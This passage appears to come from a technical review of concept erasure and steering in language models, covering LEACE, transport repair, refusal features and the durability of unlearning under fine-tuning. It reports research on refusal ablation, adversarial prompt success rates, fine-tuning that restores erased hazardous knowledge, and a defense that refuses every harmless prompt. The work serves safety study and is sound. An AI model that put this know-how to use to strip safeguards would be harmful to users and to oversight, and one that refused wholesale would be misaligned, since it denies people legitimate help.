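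An edit that uses the concept label made the concept easier to recover than no edit did. The edit subtracts from each vector the part that a regression on the tube label predicts. For a binary concept, this is Oracle LEACE up to a constant shift. Across three image models, it raised a neural network's AUROC for detecting the tube within each diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142. The mean difference δ between images with and without a tube is partly a difference between diagnoses, so subtracting all of it from images that share a diagnosis overcorrects. The network can then use the overcorrection to detect which images had a tube.

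To see whether the results generalize, He and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 face photographs labeled for attributes such as smiling or wearing earrings. They tested 85 pairs of attributes with four image models, using one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the concept. After LEACE, the average AUROC for the concept within task groups was between 0.860 and 0.900. Depending on the model, 91.5 to 97.3 percent of the original leakage above chance remained.

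These figures are weaker evidence for the incompatibility result than they seem, because neural networks that weren't given the task label did about as well (0.863 to 0.903). Most of the leakage is therefore nonlinear information that LEACE never removes. Linear leakage is a better test. For one model, CLIP, a logistic regression given the task label averaged 0.579 across all pairs and 0.619 across the third of pairs with the strongest association, an increase the theory predicts.

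Task-conditional LEACE helped mainly in that same third, where it removed about two thirds of the loss caused by forcing equal averages. Over all 85 pairs, most of them weakly associated, the improvement was not statistically significant after He and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

### What a classifier's outputs can reveal

Sometimes recovering the concept takes only a further step of computation on the erased representation. Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether a linear classifier trained for another task can reveal the concept through its decisions when the representation is linearly guarded. The answer depends on how many classes the classifier chooses between and on how "guarded" is defined.

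The theorem for two options uses a restricted family of predictors, each of which draws a straight boundary and assigns one fixed probability on one side and the complementary probability on the other. A two-way classifier's decision is a single bit, which a predictor in this family can only follow, reverse or ignore. Each of these is equivalent to applying some predictor in the family directly to the representation. So if no predictor in the family can gain anything from the representation, none can gain anything from the decision.

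Ordinary linear guardedness isn't enough for this. The clusters in the four-cluster example are linearly guarded, but a rule that answers "yes" when the coordinates sum to more than 1 gives answers that carry 0.31 bits of information about the concept. The theorem excludes this case because its family of predictors contains one with the same boundary that beats a constant guess.

Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a bound in terms of accuracy, for concepts that half of the inputs have. If no linear rule can guess the concept with accuracy more than ε above chance, then a two-way linear classifier makes each decision at rates that differ by at most 2ε between inputs with the concept and inputs without it. This is because the decision could itself serve as a guess at the concept, with accuracy ½ plus half the difference in rates. For example, if the best linear rule guesses gender with 52 percent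 accuracy, a linear classifier that separates surgeons from nurses can classify women and men as surgeons at rates that differ by at most 4 percentage points.

No such bound holds for classifiers with more options, because choosing the highest of several scores is a nonlinear step. In the four-cluster example, the highest of the scores x1 + x2, x1 − x2, −x1 + x2 and −x1 − x2 identifies the cluster and therefore the concept. More generally, if straight boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one concept label, a classifier with one option per region can reveal the concept completely.

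This matters for language models because their last step chooses among thousands of tokens. However, the result doesn't show that a model trained for an ordinary purpose will leak the concept this way. Full independence would prevent this kind of recovery, since the classifier uses only the edited representation.

### Other tokens and paths around the edit

If a developer erases a concept from one token's vector, the next layer of a transformer can copy it back from other tokens' vectors through attention, the step that combines them. Erasing it from every token separately may not be enough either. Suppose one token's vector contains a random bit K and another's contains K XOR Z, where Z is the concept. Each vector is independent of Z, so total repair would leave both unchanged, but a layer that receives both can compute Z.

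Information can also bypass an edit at the same token. A transformer layer adds its output to the vector it received, and in many models it computes that output from a normalized copy of the vector. Editing the copy changes the input to one layer's computation, but the original vector still carries the concept to the next layer.

Whether a probe can recover the concept can depend on which token positions it reads. Rupa and Andy trained a model so that a probe at a passage's last token could not distinguish memorized from unmemorized passages. To bring a new probe that averages over all tokens down to chance, they used a variant that constrains the average. This worked at middle depths, but it reduced the model's general ability more.

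*Amnesic Probing* found that after part-of-speech information was linearly erased from an early layer of BERT, later layers recovered most of it only when the model could see the word. When the word was hidden and the erasure was at the second layer, probes on later layers reached only 32.7 to 42.1 percent accuracy, compared with about 32 percent for always guessing the most common category. A plausible explanation is that a visible word can still be recognized after linear erasure, and the word usually determines its part of speech. When the word is hidden, the model has to work out its part of speech from context.

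Those experiments used INLP, which may have affected the results. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the removal step with three erasers. After INLP, probes for fine-grained parts of speech and for grammatical relations did worse than always guessing the most common category, while after mean projection or LEACE they did slightly better. Johansson showed that accuracy worse than constant guessing can be a trace of the removal itself. Later layers might use such traces. The recovery experiment used coarser categories, though, so this is only a reason to treat its results with caution.

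### Erasing at every layer

If later layers can rebuild a concept, an obvious response is to erase it at each of them. The concept-scrubbing procedure in *LEACE* does this. One can't simply fit an eraser for each layer on the original model and switch them all on together, because an edit at one layer changes the averages at the next. Concept scrubbing therefore works forward through the model:

1. Fit LEACE on the vectors entering the first layer, and apply it to them.
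2. Run the layer on the edited vectors.
3. Fit a new LEACE edit on the vectors that reach the next layer, and repeat to the end.

Belrose and colleagues used it to test how much language models rely on part of speech. They scrubbed part of speech from LLaMA and Pythia, model families from Meta and EleutherAI respectively. They fitted the edits on about 4 million tokens and measured how well the edited models predicted another 4 million. They compared LEACE with random projections of the same rank and with SAL, which also achieves linear guardedness but doesn't adjust for correlations between features. The table gives the average prediction loss in bits per byte of text, so lower is better.

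| Edit at every layer | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random projection | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
| Guessing from token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Random projections did almost no harm, so having fewer dimensions doesn't by itself explain the loss. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. But the size of the effect depends on the eraser. SAL removes the same linear signal and did far more damage, which they attribute to its effect on other features.

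LEACE's figures probably include such damage too. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models tested did worse than a predictor that uses only how common each token is. Some of the loss must come from the models' fixed layers mishandling vectors unlike those they were trained on, because missing information alone can't explain doing worse than a predictor that ignores the text.

Scrubbing guarantees that, on the distribution used for fitting, no linear probe can beat a constant guess at any of the edited points. It doesn't guarantee that the model's output is independent of the concept, because the layers between those points are nonlinear. In the earlier example where LEACE leaves a difference in the spread of x2, the next layer can compute |x2|, which averages 2.4 with the concept and 0.8 without it. The next edit removes that difference in averages, but the layer may already have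 used |x2| to compute something else, and the difference may survive in a form that doesn't affect the averages. Any nonlinear information left after the final edit can still affect the last layer's output and the choice of token.

If the vectors of all tokens at one layer were jointly independent of the concept, and nothing bypassed the edit, everything the model computed from them would also be independent of the concept, so repeated edits would be unnecessary. But the edit would have to match the joint distribution of all the vectors. For a text of 1,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers per vector, that distribution has about four million dimensions.

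## What do these guarantees say about a model's safety behavior?

Erasure guarantees imply very little directly about a model's safety behavior. They limit what a predictor can learn about a concept from a representation, whereas a safety behavior, such as refusing harmful requests or avoiding toxic text, depends on how the model uses the information it has. If a representation is independent of the concept, and the rest of the model computes only from that representation, the model will behave in a given way equally often whether or not the concept is present. But the guarantee doesn't determine how often, and it holds only for inputs distributed like those used to fit the edit.

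### Information, use and behavior

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes criteria for deciding whether part of a language model represents a property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) summarizes two of them. The model's internal vectors must carry information about the property, and the model must use that information to perform its task. A probe tests only the first of these criteria.

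Information can be present in a model without having much effect on its behavior. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in sequences such as ([{}]). They used probes to estimate how many brackets were open at each point, and on harder versions of the task the estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true numbers. Removing the directions that these probes used did not lower the models' accuracy on those versions, but blocking each closing bracket's access to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points.

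The opposite can also happen. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors for the objects changed the models' answers, even though probes recovered little about the count from those vectors. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well, but replacing the vectors no longer affected the answers.

A direction that works well for a probe may be a poor choice for changing behavior. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that separates true statements from false ones and split it into smaller features. Removing features chosen partly for their level of activity changed the model's answers 17.6 percent of the time, nearly three times as often as removing the features best aligned with the probe.

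Erasure can help test whether a model uses a concept, but a change in behavior isn't enough evidence by itself. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* describes two further checks. Erasing the concept should hurt performance more than removing the same amount of random information, and giving the model the correct concept labels should restore performance to near normal. Barez and colleagues warn that imperfect erasure confounds these experiments. An edit may damage other features or leave a copy of the concept that the model continues to use.

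### Erasure doesn't choose the behavior

If a developer makes a representation fully independent of whether a prompt is toxic, and the rest of the model uses only that representation, the model must produce toxic text at the same rate after toxic and non-toxic prompts. That rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

For example, suppose the model produces toxic text whenever a certain score is above 0. The scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centered at −2 for non-toxic prompts and at 2 for toxic ones. Toxic text then follows 2 percent of non-toxic prompts and 98 percent of toxic ones. Total repair moves both curves to their barycenter, whose center depends on the shares of the two groups in the fitting data:

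- If 90 percent of the fitting data is non-toxic, both curves move to −1.6, and toxic text follows 5 percent of prompts of either kind.
- If the groups are equally large, both curves move to 0, and the rate is 50 percent.
- If 90 percent of the data is toxic, both curves move to 1.6, and the rate is 95 percent.

All three repairs achieve independence. If 95 percent of real prompts are non-toxic, the unedited model produces toxic text 7 percent of the time, so the repair fitted on equal groups would increase toxic output sevenfold.

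Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Representation Surgery* that erasure makes sense for gender bias, where the aim is for a model to treat two groups alike. For toxicity, the aim is for the model to produce only non-toxic text. They warn that a model that loses the ability to distinguish toxic from non-toxic text might produce toxic text more often.

### Steering one group onto the other

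Steering moves the source group's representations toward those of the target group and leaves the target group unchanged. In the example, steering toxic prompts onto non-toxic ones moves the upper curve from 2 to −2, so toxic text follows only 2 percent of prompts of either kind. The representations are then as independent of the concept as they are after total repair, but the developer has also chosen where the common distribution lies.

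Singh and colleagues look for the affine map of the source group that gives both groups the same average with the smallest mean squared change. They prove that adding the difference between the averages to every source vector is optimal. We can see this by splitting the mean squared movement into two parts:

mean squared movement = (length of the average movement)² + variance of the movement.

Matching the averages fixes the first part. The second part is zero when every point moves by the same vector, which is a translation. Many researchers already steered models by adding such a vector, and this result gives a justification for the practice.

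Singh and colleagues prove that the smallest affine edit that also matches the covariances is the transport map between normal distributions with the two groups' means and covariances. As with QLEACE, the edited groups have identical distributions if both were normal, but may still differ otherwise.

Steering moves points further than repair does, measured by mean squared distance. If a share p of inputs belongs to the source group and W₂ is the distance between the groups, the mean squared distance moved is p·W₂² for steering onto the target and p(1 − p)·W₂² for repair to the barycenter. When the groups are equally large, it is twice as large for steering.

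If steering makes the distribution of source vectors exactly match that of target vectors, later layers that use only the steered vector will produce each behavior equally often on source and target inputs. Matching only averages or covariances does not guarantee this, because the later layers are nonlinear. Steering also requires knowing which inputs belong to the source group, which in practice a developer has to guess.

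### Bias and toxicity in early experiments

Singh and colleagues first tested steering on the biographies, using vectors from BERT and two other language models. A small neural network predicted gender from the vectors with 96.8 percent accuracy. The researchers moved the vectors it classified as male toward those of women's biographies, then trained a new logistic regression to predict professions. In the table, "gap" summarizes how differently the profession classifier recognizes women and men in the same profession.

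| Edit | BERT: gap | BERT: accuracy | GPT-2: gap | GPT-2: accuracy | Llama 2 7B: gap | Llama 2 7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | 79.9% | 0.168 | 67.6% | 0.143 | 78.6% |
| LEACE | 0.137 | 79.7% | 0.093 | 67.0% | 0.133 | 79.5% |
| Match averages | 0.141 | 79.7% | 0.094 | 67.0% | 0.139 | 79.7% |
| Match averages and covariances | 0.093 | 78.5% | 0.070 | 66.0% | 0.085 | 78.3% |

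Matching averages did about as well as LEACE, which also equalizes averages. Matching both averages and covariances reduced the gap further in all three models, but lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points. It also largely stopped biographies of the same gender from clustering. About 52 percent of a biography's 128 nearest neighbors had the same gender, which Singh and colleagues give as the chance level.

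The toxicity experiment used the large version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Singh and colleagues fitted the edits on online comments labeled for toxicity and applied them to the last hidden vector before each new token. They edited a vector only if it was closer to the toxic average than to the non-toxic one. For each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts, the model generated 25 short continuations, which an automatic classifier scored for toxicity from 0 to 1.

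| Edit | Average score of the most toxic continuation | Rate of toxic output | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.7 |
| Match averages | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.0 |
| Match averages and covariances | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 |

Steering reduced toxic output but didn't eliminate it, and it made the text less fluent. The best competing method in their comparison, DExperts, did better on all three measures (0.21, 0.02 and 27.2). Singh and colleagues suggest one reason is that they fitted the edits on the last tokens of complete sentences but applied them at every step of generation, where the vectors have a different distribution. The averages and covariances were therefore guaranteed to match only for the complete sentences, not for the text the model was writing.

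### Erasure, swapping and redirection

*MidSteer* describes erasure and steering with one kind of equation. In each case, f is the smallest affine edit that gives the edited representation a required covariance with the concept label. Changing the required covariance changes what the edit does:

- **Erasure (LEACE):** Cov(f(X), Z) = 0.
- **Swap:** Cov(f(X), Z) = −Cov(X, Z).
- **Redirection:** Cov(f(X), Z₁) = Cov(X, Z₂), where Z₁ is the label for the source concept and Z₂ the label for the target.

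Redirection becomes erasure if no input has the target concept, because the right-hand side is then zero. Unlike the edits of Singh and colleagues, all three apply the same map to every input and don't require the input's label.

These equations also show that an edit can change behavior without removing information. The smallest swap subtracts twice as much as LEACE does, so it moves each point to where LEACE would have put it and then the same distance again in the same direction. Repeating the swap returns every point to its original position, so no information is lost. Redirection also usually leaves the source concept detectable. If the target concept had a nonzero covariance with the original representation, the source concept has that same covariance with the edited one, so by the theorem behind LEACE, a linear probe can detect it.

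Gaintseva and colleagues tested these edits on an image generator by turning horses into motorcycles. Both the swap and redirection worked, but the swap also affected requests for motorcycles. It lowered a score for how well those images matched the word "motorcycle" from 70.7 to 53.3, while redirection left the score at 70.7.

Another test redirected toxicity toward helpfulness in Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model. With all methods at a strength setting of 5, redirection lowered the average toxicity score on toxic prompts from 0.371 to 0.281, while the helpfulness score stayed at 0.117. The swap reduced toxicity only to 0.346. Ordinary steering along the mean difference raised it to 0.380 and lowered a score for unrelated topics from 8.46 to 3.11. The basic setting is 1 for redirection and 2 for the other two methods. The optimality theorem for redirection covers only its basic setting,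 so the experiment supports the stronger edit as a practical method but doesn't test the theorem.

### Refusal and the recognition of harm

Refusal depends heavily on low-dimensional linear features, so linear edits can suppress it. *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* (2026) reports that transport edits can too. Suppressing refusal doesn't show that a model has lost its information about harm. If a model never refuses, you can't use refusal to tell which requests are harmful, just as you can't use a probe that always gives the same answer. In both cases, another predictor may still recover the concept perfectly.

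In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that with refusal suppressed in OLMo-3, a probe still identified moral content with 100 percent accuracy, and the model's score on moral judgments changed by only 0.02. The representation of moral content had formed during pretraining, while the features behind refusal came mostly from later training. The main causal experiment covers only OLMo-3, and in a Llama model, refusal seemed to depend on a broader range of moral content.

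*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers causal evidence for the same distinction. The researchers gave models harmless instructions and asked them whether each instruction could cause harm. Shifting the representation along a harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". The answer generally stayed "No" when they shifted it along a refusal direction, although this could make the model refuse the instruction itself.

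A developer can use the information that remains. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from a model's internal representation of harmfulness. It identified 75 percent of harmful requests written to persuade the model Qwen2 to comply, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content, identified 17.8 percent. Erasing harmfulness from those representations would have disabled the detector.

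Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the information to strengthen refusal. They found that models often represent content as harmful while writing it, even when they didn't represent the request as harmful, but that this doesn't lead them to stop. Their method, HARC, fine-tunes the model so that representations of harmful requests and responses have large components along both the harmfulness and refusal directions. It reduced the average success rate of four kinds of adversarial prompts from 43 to 9 percent on Llama 3.1 8B and from 63 to 13 percent on Qwen 2.5 7B. Wrongful refusals on one test of harmless prompts also fell, from 10.9 to 3.5 percent on Llama and from 9.1 to 2.6 percent on Qwen.

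HARC helped much less when the model didn't represent a request as harmful. For one kind of adversarial prompt, the attack success rate fell only from 35 to 29 percent on Llama and from 42 to 34 percent on Qwen. The representations of these prompts resembled those of harmless ones, so the training had little to strengthen. Chua and colleagues also didn't test HARC against attackers who know how it works.

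Conversely, the behavior can continue without the information. A model that refuses everything, for example, needs no information about harm. One of the defenses that Chua and colleagues used for comparison came close to this on Qwen. Adversarial prompts succeeded only 1.9 percent of the time, which would look excellent on its own, but the model also refused every harmless prompt in two tests.

Refusal rates also can't show why a defense fails. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that an unusual prompt format could damage the model's representation of harm or only interfere with how the model uses it. A damaged representation calls for more or better safety data, while interference with its use calls for repairing the connection between recognizing harm and refusing. The paper's attempt to distinguish the two problems with a probe failed.

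### When the inputs change

The proofs for LEACE and transport repair apply to the distribution used to fit them. A safety behavior has to hold on inputs the developer didn't anticipate, including some chosen to make it fail.

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove that no useful representation can stay independent of group membership under every possible distribution of inputs. Their proof assumes that each input belongs to exactly one of two groups, such as harmful and harmless requests:

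1. Take any yes-or-no decision that isn't the same for all inputs. There must be inputs in one group that get "yes" and inputs in the other that get "no".
2. Consider a new distribution in which half of the inputs are of the first kind and half are of the second.
3. On this distribution, the decision identifies the group every time.

Any representation that isn't constant allows at least one such decision, so the result applies to every eraser that keeps some information, however well it worked on the original data.

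The interval example shows that a small change in the inputs can break the guarantee. Representations without the concept were spread evenly over [2, 3] and those with it over [−3, −2], and total repair shifted both onto [−½, ½]. Suppose new inputs come only from [2.5, 3] and [−3, −2.5]. The repair was designed for all of these values, but the same shifts now send the groups to [0, ½] and [−½, 0], so the sign of the repaired value reveals the concept.

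Lechner and colleagues consider the worst possible change in distribution, but some of the transport guarantee survives if the change is limited. Let ε₀ and ε₁ be the total variation distances between the old and new distributions of the two groups. Applying a fixed repair map can't increase these distances, so the repaired groups are at most ε₀ + ε₁ apart. If both distances are 0.05, no predictor can exceed 55 percent balanced accuracy. In the interval example both are 0.5, so the bound allows perfect prediction, and perfect prediction is possible there.

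If only the concept's frequency changes, independence still holds, because it compares the distributions within each group. The equal group averages that LEACE produces also stay equal, but they are sensitive to rare, extreme inputs. If 1 percent of one group moves by 100 units in the same direction, that group's average moves by one unit.

Even if the distribution does not change, a guarantee about frequencies is a poor guide to what a determined user can achieve. In the toxicity example, exact steering reduces the rate of toxic text to 2.3 percent for prompts of either kind. Someone who tries 30 independent prompts has about a 50 percent chance of getting toxic text at least once, and someone who can search for prompts that work will have a better chance. Ruling out toxic text would require a guarantee about each permitted input, which neither linear erasure nor optimal transport provides.

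### Reshaping the training data

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, found that language models trained to refuse harmful requests did so much less reliably on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. They trained the models with ReFT and LoFiT, two methods that learn small edits to a model's internal vectors. After this training, ordinary harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B succeeded at most 6 percent of the time, but adversarial ones succeeded about 44 percent.

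The proposed remedy, COCA (concept concentration), changes the training data. GPT-4o rewrites the response to each harmful request so that it first reasons about the request, then names any unsafe concepts and checks for them, and finally refuses. The aim is to make harmful and harmless requests easier to separate with a linear boundary, so that linear edits work better. The training set had 10,000 harmful requests and 60,000 helpful ones. The table gives success rates for harmful requests before and after the change in data.

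| Model and method | Ordinary requests | Adversarial requests, average of six kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoFiT | 2.5% → 0.0% | 44.9% → 10.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ReFT | 6.0% → 0.7% | 44.3% → 22.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, LoFiT | 6.0% → 0.0% | 40.0% → 16.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ReFT | 6.5% → 2.7% | 39.5% → 20.6% |

With LoFiT, the models didn't become less useful. Llama's average score on math and programming tests went from 43.6 to 44.3 percent, and Qwen's rate of refusing safe prompts fell from 32.8 to 21.2 percent. An affine edit that needs no training limited adversarial attacks on Llama to a 9.3 percent success rate, but the model averaged only 7.3 percent on the same math and programming tests.

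COCA trains a model to state what is harmful about a request and to act on that judgment, which makes harmful responses rarer. Although COCA is described as concept erasure, it doesn't remove the model's knowledge of what is harmful.

It is less clear that the improvement comes from making unsafe concepts more linear. Training LoFiT on a different set of reasoning data reduced adversarial success to 17.1 percent on Llama and 18.6 percent on Qwen, so much of the benefit may come from reasoning before answering. But naming the specific concept seems to matter, because all six kinds of adversarial prompt succeeded more often on Llama when Yang and colleagues replaced the concept's name with the same general phrase for every harmful request.

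One theorem in the COCA paper wrongly implies that an edit can never make a representation independent of a concept and still preserve useful information. If the concept affects only one coordinate and another coordinate is independent of it, deleting the first makes the representation independent of the concept and keeps the second.

Yang and colleagues also argue that their training concentrates the covariance between the representation and the harm label in one direction. But for a yes-or-no label this covariance is always a single vector, so the result doesn't show that nonlinear information about harm is gone. In their two-dimensional plots of the representations, harmful and helpful prompts looked more clearly separated after COCA. A more direct test would apply LEACE before and after the change in training data and measure how well a nonlinear probe can still detect harmful requests.

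## Does a safety behavior stay removed or installed after further training?

Neither guarantee covers further training, because linear guardedness and independence both describe the representations that one fixed set of weights produces, and further training changes the weights. In experiments, fine-tuning has often restored removed knowledge within a few dozen steps, even when tests and probes had suggested it was gone. The knowledge stayed absent much longer when the weights had never held it, or when a freshly initialized network was trained on the edited model's outputs.

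### Why the guarantees end when training begins

The two-class example shows how training can undermine both guarantees. Ablation deletes x1 but leaves a difference in the spread of x2, so the best balanced accuracy is 74 percent. Total repair lowers it to 50 percent. Now suppose each edit stays in place while training changes the earlier layers so that they also encode the concept in x2, lowering x2 by 1 when the concept is absent and raising it by 1 when it is present.

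- Ablation still deletes x1, but the group averages now differ by 2 along x2. The best balanced accuracy rises from 74 to 78 percent.
- Total repair still multiplies x2 by 2 without the concept and by ⅔ with it. The averages become −2 and ⅔, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups, and the best balanced accuracy rises from 50 to 75 percent.

The same change in the weights breaks both guarantees and cuts repair's advantage from 24 points to less than 4. Training favors such a change whenever the concept helps reduce the loss, because the earlier layers still receive inputs that contain the concept.

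The stronger guarantee lasts longer in one case. Suppose training changes only the layers after the edit, the inputs keep the same distribution, and no information bypasses the edit. The edited representations then keep their distribution too. If they are independent of the concept, the later layers cannot learn to recover it. Linear guardedness does not prevent this recovery, since the later layers could learn to compute |x2|. Even with the stronger guarantee, training could still teach the model to produce toxic text after every prompt.

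Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes layers before and after an edit, and sometimes the edit itself. *K-Bench* (2026), an unlearning benchmark, distinguishes methods that change the weights from methods that intervene only while the model runs. A run-time edit leaves the weights unchanged, so switching it off restores the original model.

### What a durability guarantee would have to say

A guarantee about further training would need a lower bound on the data or computing required for relearning. For example, it might state that no training method in some class 𝒜, starting from the edited weights θ and using fewer than N examples, can raise the rate of the unwanted behavior above b. If B measures that rate and A(θ, D) are the weights after method A trains on data D, the condition is

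B(A(θ, D)) ≤ b for every A in 𝒜 and every D with fewer than N examples.

The class 𝒜 has the same role here as the class of predictors in guardedness, so a bound for one training method doesn't guarantee anything about another.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, say that no earlier method for resisting training came with a theoretical guarantee. They derive one from the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. A loss with two weights illustrates the idea:

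½(L·a² + m·b²), with L much larger than m.

Suppose relearning requires b to shrink. Each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies a by 1 − ηL and b by 1 − ηm. If η is above 2/L, a grows without limit and training diverges. With a smaller η, halving b takes at least about 0.35·L/m steps, or about 3,500 steps if L is 10,000 times m.

SpecDef, a defense against fine-tuning, rewrites some weight matrices to make the loss surface much more sharply curved while keeping the model's outputs practically the same. At high enough settings, fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion parameters diverged at every learning rate tested. SpecDef makes the weights hard to train without removing any knowledge, so a durability guarantee need not depend on how much information a model contains.

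The paper's general convergence formulas give a number of training steps sufficient to reach a low loss, so by themselves they don't rule out faster relearning. Rosati and colleagues also prove that someone who understands this kind of defense can restore fast training using resources that grow only linearly with the size of the model. They conclude that lasting security will need methods that do more than slow training down.

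The choice of optimizer also matters. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) presents a method designed to delay relearning by gradient descent. In a test on the image generator Stable Diffusion, the method was about as vulnerable as existing methods when relearning used Adam, a common optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

### What the weights still hold

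The natural counterpart of independence for weights comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. Let Y be the answer to a factual question, such as whether an organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. An unlearning method U removes the fact from the weights θ if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information. In other words, if the true answer had been different, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different.

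No one can check the condition directly on a single model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They took sets of facts that can't be inferred from one another, applied unlearning to all of them, retrained the model on four fifths of the facts, and asked about the rest. Retraining on unrelated facts can't teach the model the remaining ones, so if it can now answer questions about them, its weights must have kept the information.

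The experiments covered three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. For facts learned in pretraining, the retrained models reached at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. Guessing alone would earn a substantial score on this measure because the questions were multiple choice. But the accuracies returned close to their original levels, so most of the information had been hidden rather than removed.

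The result was different for made-up birthdays that the researchers had recently taught the model by fine-tuning, where two of the three methods kept recovery below 35 percent. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, tests on recently taught facts make unlearning look more durable than it is for older knowledge. It would also mean that safety behaviors, which developers usually add late in training, may be easier to remove than what the model learned first.

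A probe reads only the vector that the model computes for a particular input, so it can miss information that is in the weights but not in that vector. Deeb and Roger give the example of RMU, a method that pushes the representations of dangerous text toward a random direction. Probes on RMU models had low accuracy, yet other researchers could still get the models to reveal the information.

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) raises the same problem. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, start from the observation that a language model can judge whether a text sounds like an expert's or a novice's. They fine-tune the model toward new probabilities for the next token:

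p_new(token) ∝ p(token) · [p(token | novice) / p(token | expert)]^η.

The "novice" introduction attributes the text to someone who doesn't know the subject, the "expert" introduction attributes it to someone who does, and η controls the strength of the change. Suppose a technical term normally has a probability of 0.2, but 0.1 after the novice introduction and 0.4 after the expert one. With η = 1, its weight falls to 0.2 × (0.1/0.4) = 0.05 before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Another term in the training loss keeps the model's behavior the same on unrelated text.

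ELM does extremely well on the usual tests of erasure. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test used as a stand-in for dangerous biological knowledge, it lowered a Llama 3 model's accuracy from 71.3 to 32.2 percent, where guessing gives 25 percent. The model's general knowledge score fell only from 63.7 to 61.6 percent. In another model treated with ELM, linear probes on every layer had close to chance accuracy.

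Rosati and colleagues then measured how long such results last by fine-tuning edited versions of Llama 3.1 8B and counting the steps until accuracy on WMDP-Bio passed 60 percent. The table gives the lowest average number of steps across the learning rates they tried.

| Method | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Steps to pass 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 23 |
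| NPO (trains against the unwanted answers) | 28.2% | 40 |
| TAR (designed to resist fine-tuning) | 29.0% | 66 |

ELM had the lowest accuracy before fine-tuning but recovered fastest of the four methods, in 20 steps. The unedited model needed almost as many steps to improve from 48 percent. How thoroughly a method hides knowledge therefore does not reliably predict how long the knowledge stays hidden.

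Rupa and Andy found the same with a memorized secret. Training on the secret brought it back within one to three steps, depending on which part of the model they had edited, while the unedited model needed two. This training could have taught the secret anew, but a probe still detected the memorization perfectly in the edited model, so there was little reason to think the edit had removed it.

Defenses also tend to be less durable in outside tests than their developers report. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark covering 21 models and nine kinds of tampering, cites an observation that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defenses last several hundred. One of the newest methods, in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), adds terms to NPO that reshape the loss around the model's weights. After relearning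 from 60 examples, accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 36 percent, compared with 63 percent for NPO alone. This is a clear improvement, but relearning from 60 examples is a mild test.

### Matching a model that never learned

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether making a model behave exactly like one that never saw the unwanted data is enough for unlearning to succeed. In one experiment, they trained a small language model on English and Korean and a second one, the "oracle", only on English. They then trained two more models to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on texts in both languages. One started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

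Both models came to match the oracle almost perfectly. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on Korean, the one that started from the bilingual weights learned it much faster than the oracle did, while the one that started from random weights learned it at about the oracle's speed. The same happened with arithmetic, where the models were supposed to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. Two models can therefore behave almost identically but relearn at very different speeds, because of what their weights retain from earlier training.

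The researchers turned this into a method. They first suppress the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning technique, then distill the result by training a randomly initialized model to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. The new model learns only from those outputs, so it has no access to abilities that they don't show. Distillation slowed relearning for all three unlearning techniques they tried, sometimes almost to the oracle's level. It worked least well for RMU on arithmetic, where the suppressed model still solved 6.8 percent of the unwanted problems and only 62 percent of the wanted ones.

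Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so they also developed UNDO, which damages the suppressed model's weights only partly before repairing them by distillation:

θ_new = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + αβ·N.

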